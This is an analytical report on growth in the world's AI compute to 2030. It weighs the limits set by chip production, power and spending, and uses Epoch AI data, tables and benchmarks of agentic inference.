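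After that, the supply of AI chips could grow only as fast as the capacity to manufacture them. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that annual growth in the world's AI compute will fall from 2.2-fold today to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of limits in EUV lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines. More spending can raise production, but slowly. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new memory production lines and the EUV machines to equip them.

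### How much power the sites have

The world's AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Throughput per watt at the largest sites must therefore have grown about 43% a year, close to the 40% that Epoch AI reports for leading chips.

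Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for computing equipment, followed by SpaceX's Colossus 2 with 946 MW. These figures exclude cooling and power losses, which add 20–40%. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Growth from New Carlisle's present capacity to that level would be about 70% a year, well below the recent pace. A larger project could still overtake Fairwater, because Epoch AI lists planned sites only once construction has begun.

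A company that doubles its spending on chips also needs about twice as much power. Price-performance and energy efficiency have improved at about the same rate, so the watts needed per dollar of chips have stayed roughly flat, as Epoch AI points out.

Analysts disagree about how hard it will be to supply enough power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) predicts that power will become the main constraint, because a leading system in 2030 would need as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce. A December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The disagreement is partly about time. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) estimates that building the power supply for a large training run would cost about 40% as much as the GPUs and take three to five years with gas or solar. Power therefore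 limits what a developer can run next year much more strictly than what it can run in 2030.

### More chips or better chips

Pilz and colleagues collected data on 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025. These systems' 16-bit throughput grew 2.5-fold a year. This growth can be split into factors in three ways, one for each ceiling. The price-performance figure comes from the growth in throughput and cost, and the other figures are measured trends. The trends were fitted separately, so the products of the factors don't match exactly.

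| Ceiling | More resources per year | Better hardware per year | Hardware's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 1.6 times the chips | 1.6 times the throughput per chip | 50% |
| Power | 2.0 times the power | 1.34 times the efficiency | 30% |
| Money | 1.9 times the cost | 1.3 times the price-performance | 30% |

Better chips seem to explain half of the growth in compute when the analyst counts chips, but only 30% when counting watts or dollars, because each new chip also used more power and cost more. These shares compare logarithms, because the factors multiply.

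Even the number of chips is ambiguous. The table below shows Nvidia's sales, excluding the H20, a slowed-down chip for China. The first two rows come from Epoch AI. The third is Epoch AI's spending estimates divided by the prices they imply, about $37,000 for the GB200 and $42,000 for the GB300.

| Quarter | Packages | Logic dies | H100-equivalents | Per package | Per die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
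| Q1 2023 | 0.15 million | 0.15 million | 0.09 million | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Q3 2024 | 0.79 million | 0.79 million | 0.79 million | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Q4 2025 | 1.20 million | 2.37 million | 2.99 million | 2.5 | 1.3 |

From early 2023 to late 2024, most of the growth in computing power sold came from making more chips. Over the next five quarters, computing power sold per quarter rose 3.8-fold. Whether this came mostly from better chips or from more silicon depends on the unit counted. The number of packages rose 1.5-fold and the computing power of each rose 2.5-fold, but each Blackwell package holds two large dies, so the number of dies rose 3.0-fold and the computing power of each only 1.3-fold. The die count is more informative for forecasting what factories can supply.

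Google's computing power also grew through both more chips and faster ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of Google's TPUs through its partner Broadcom rose about 65% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, while their total computing power doubled, so throughput per chip rose only about 21%.

Extrapolating their trends, Pilz and colleagues forecast that the leading system of June 2026 would have the computing power of 500,000 H100s, use 600 MW and contain $14 billion of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus site had already reached the equivalent of 760,000 H100s by the end of May. New Carlisle's 1.1 GW and $35 billion were also far above the forecast, even after adding about $6 billion to the forecast for a 600 MW system's building. The leading sites beat the trend because they were bigger, not because their hardware was more efficient than expected.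 The forecast implied 830 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and New Carlisle has about 640.

Epoch AI's 2024 study forecast that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030, about 5,000 times as large as the run for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It divided the growth into four parts:

- a fourfold gain in hardware efficiency, from growth of 28% a year
- a twofold gain from moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers
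- a threefold gain from longer training runs
- about 200 times as much power, or roughly 6 GW.

The hardware part of the projection has held up, as FP8 operations per joule also grew 28% a year from the H100 to Rubin. The estimate of the power supply now looks much too low. The study projected about 30 GW for all AI data centres in the US by 2030. AI data centres worldwide reached that level in late 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US. If power is distributed the same way, the US already had around 22 GW by then, with five years to go.

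The *Compute Forecast* in AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also splits growth in AI compute between more efficient chips and higher chip production. It projects that together they will multiply the world's stock of AI compute by 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to about 20 million at the end of that year, 44 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027.

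Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported a stock of more than 15 million. Its quarterly sales estimates for all of 2025 imply that buyers received about 14 million that year, which brings the total to about 20 million, in line with the forecast. Computing power sold per quarter has since grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would reach about 55 million by the end of 2026, so the AI 2027 forecast was slightly too low.

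A single developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's if the developer takes a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, and that its computing power grew about fourfold a year because its hardware also improved. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

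### A projection to 2030

The three ceilings can be used to project the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2030. The projection starts at the end of 2025, with 20 million H100-equivalents installed, 30 GW of site power, and annual sales of 14 million H100-equivalents for $196 billion.

| Annual growth, 2025–2030 | Low | Central | High | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site power | 30% | 50% | 70% | Low: fastest growth the 2024 study thought achievable for all US data centres. High: the largest sites under construction |
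| Energy efficiency | 28% | 34% | 40% | The 2024 study, Pilz and colleagues, and Epoch AI's trend for leading chips |
| Spending on chips | 20% | 40% | 60% | High: roughly the growth from 2024 to 2025. The others assume a slowdown |
| Price-performance | 32% | 40% | 49% | Epoch AI's slower and faster trends |
| Logic dies for AI | 32% | 46% | 59% | AI's share of advanced wafers rises from 12% to 30%, 50% or 75%, while total output grows 10% a year |
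| Throughput per die | 19% | 31% | 45% | From the H100 to Rubin, in FP16 (low) and FP8 (high) |

The high figure for power gives 426 GW in 2030, close to the AI Futures Project's forecast of 435 GW. The central figure for spending gives about $1.05 trillion a year for chips alone.

The power ceiling is the present stock multiplied by five years of growth in power and efficiency. In the central case it is 20 million × 1.5^5 × 1.34^5, or about 660 million H100-equivalents. The money and production ceilings are each the present stock plus five years of sales. Under the money ceiling, sales grow by a factor of 1.40 × 1.40 = 1.96 a year, so the total is 20 million + 14 million × (1.96 + 1.96² + … + 1.96^5), or about 820 million. The production ceiling is calculated in the same way.

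| Ceiling, in millions of H100-equivalents | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 260 | 660 | 1,530 |
| Production | 350 | 750 | 1,590 |
| Money | 360 | 820 | 1,850 |

Power sets the lowest ceiling in all three cases, followed by production, the same order as in Epoch AI's 2024 study. But in the central case the two ceilings differ by only 14%, far less than the uncertainty in either, so the order could easily change. Production would become the lowest ceiling if AI got only 30% of advanced wafers and the other inputs stayed at their central values.

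The central estimate is 33 times the present stock, or a doubling every year, with a range from 13 to 76 times. Even the central figure is probably a little optimistic, because the total will fall short if any one of the three ceilings is lower than expected. If all three had the same median and independent errors, the chance that all of them exceeded that median would be only one in eight. The real effect is smaller, since a weak generation of chips would lower all three together.

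Hardware progress matters most where it affects the lowest ceiling. Halving one growth rate at a time gives these results:

| Change | New lowest ceiling | Stock in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Power | 660 million |
| Efficiency grows 17% a year instead of 34% | Power | 330 million |
| Price-performance grows 20% instead of 40% | Money | 450 million |
| Throughput per die grows 15.5% instead of 31% | Production | 460 million |

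If efficiency grows half as fast, the projected stock halves too. The world would then need about 510 GW, instead of 260 GW, to run the 750 million H100-equivalents that factories could supply. Doubling the growth rate would raise the stock by only 14%, because production would then become the limit.

A halving is not the most likely outcome, because chips already on sale provide some of the gain. Today's stock uses about 1,500 watts per H100-equivalent, including power for the rest of the site. Rubin needs about 620 watts, using the overheads estimated earlier. Replacing today's stock with Rubin would therefore multiply computing power per watt by 2.4, compared with the factor of 4.3 that the central case needs by 2030.

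To estimate the compute available for a training run from the installed stock, a forecaster must also assume what share of the chips one company can use, their utilisation and the length of the run. Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed that one company could gather 10–40% of the supply for a training run. Applying that share to 660 million H100-equivalents, at 40% utilisation for 100 days, gives 4.5 × 10^29 to 1.8 × 10^30 8-bit operations, two to nine times the study's forecast for 2030. Communication between chips could lower utilisation in runs of that size, and a company that also serves customers may not want to use so many chips for training.

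### When peak throughput misses the gain

The projection counts peak operations, which understates progress for some work. One example is agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks in many steps, such as writing and testing software. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's index of inference performance also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which often limit this work more than arithmetic does. Each unit of peak throughput had become about 1.8 times as useful for agents. A forecaster who used peak figures would have missed more than a third of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale.

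The extra gain doesn't apply to all uses, since faster memory helps large training runs less. Any part of the gain that comes from higher utilisation also can't continue for long.

Benchmarks of complete systems show even larger gaps. The testing firm Artificial Analysis replays the work of real coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve at once, per megawatt of measured power, at a speed users would accept. Forkast, a news site, reports that a system of 72 GB300 chips served 91,507 agents per megawatt, about 20 times as many as the H200. The GB300's peak operations per joule are at most four times the H200's, even when comparing the GB300 at FP4 with the H200 at FP8.

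A system with eight of AMD's MI355X chips served only 3,551 agents per megawatt, although the MI355X and the GB300 have nearly the same peak FP16 throughput. Artificial Analysis set up the AMD system itself, so some of the 26-fold gap may reflect software that AMD's own engineers could improve.
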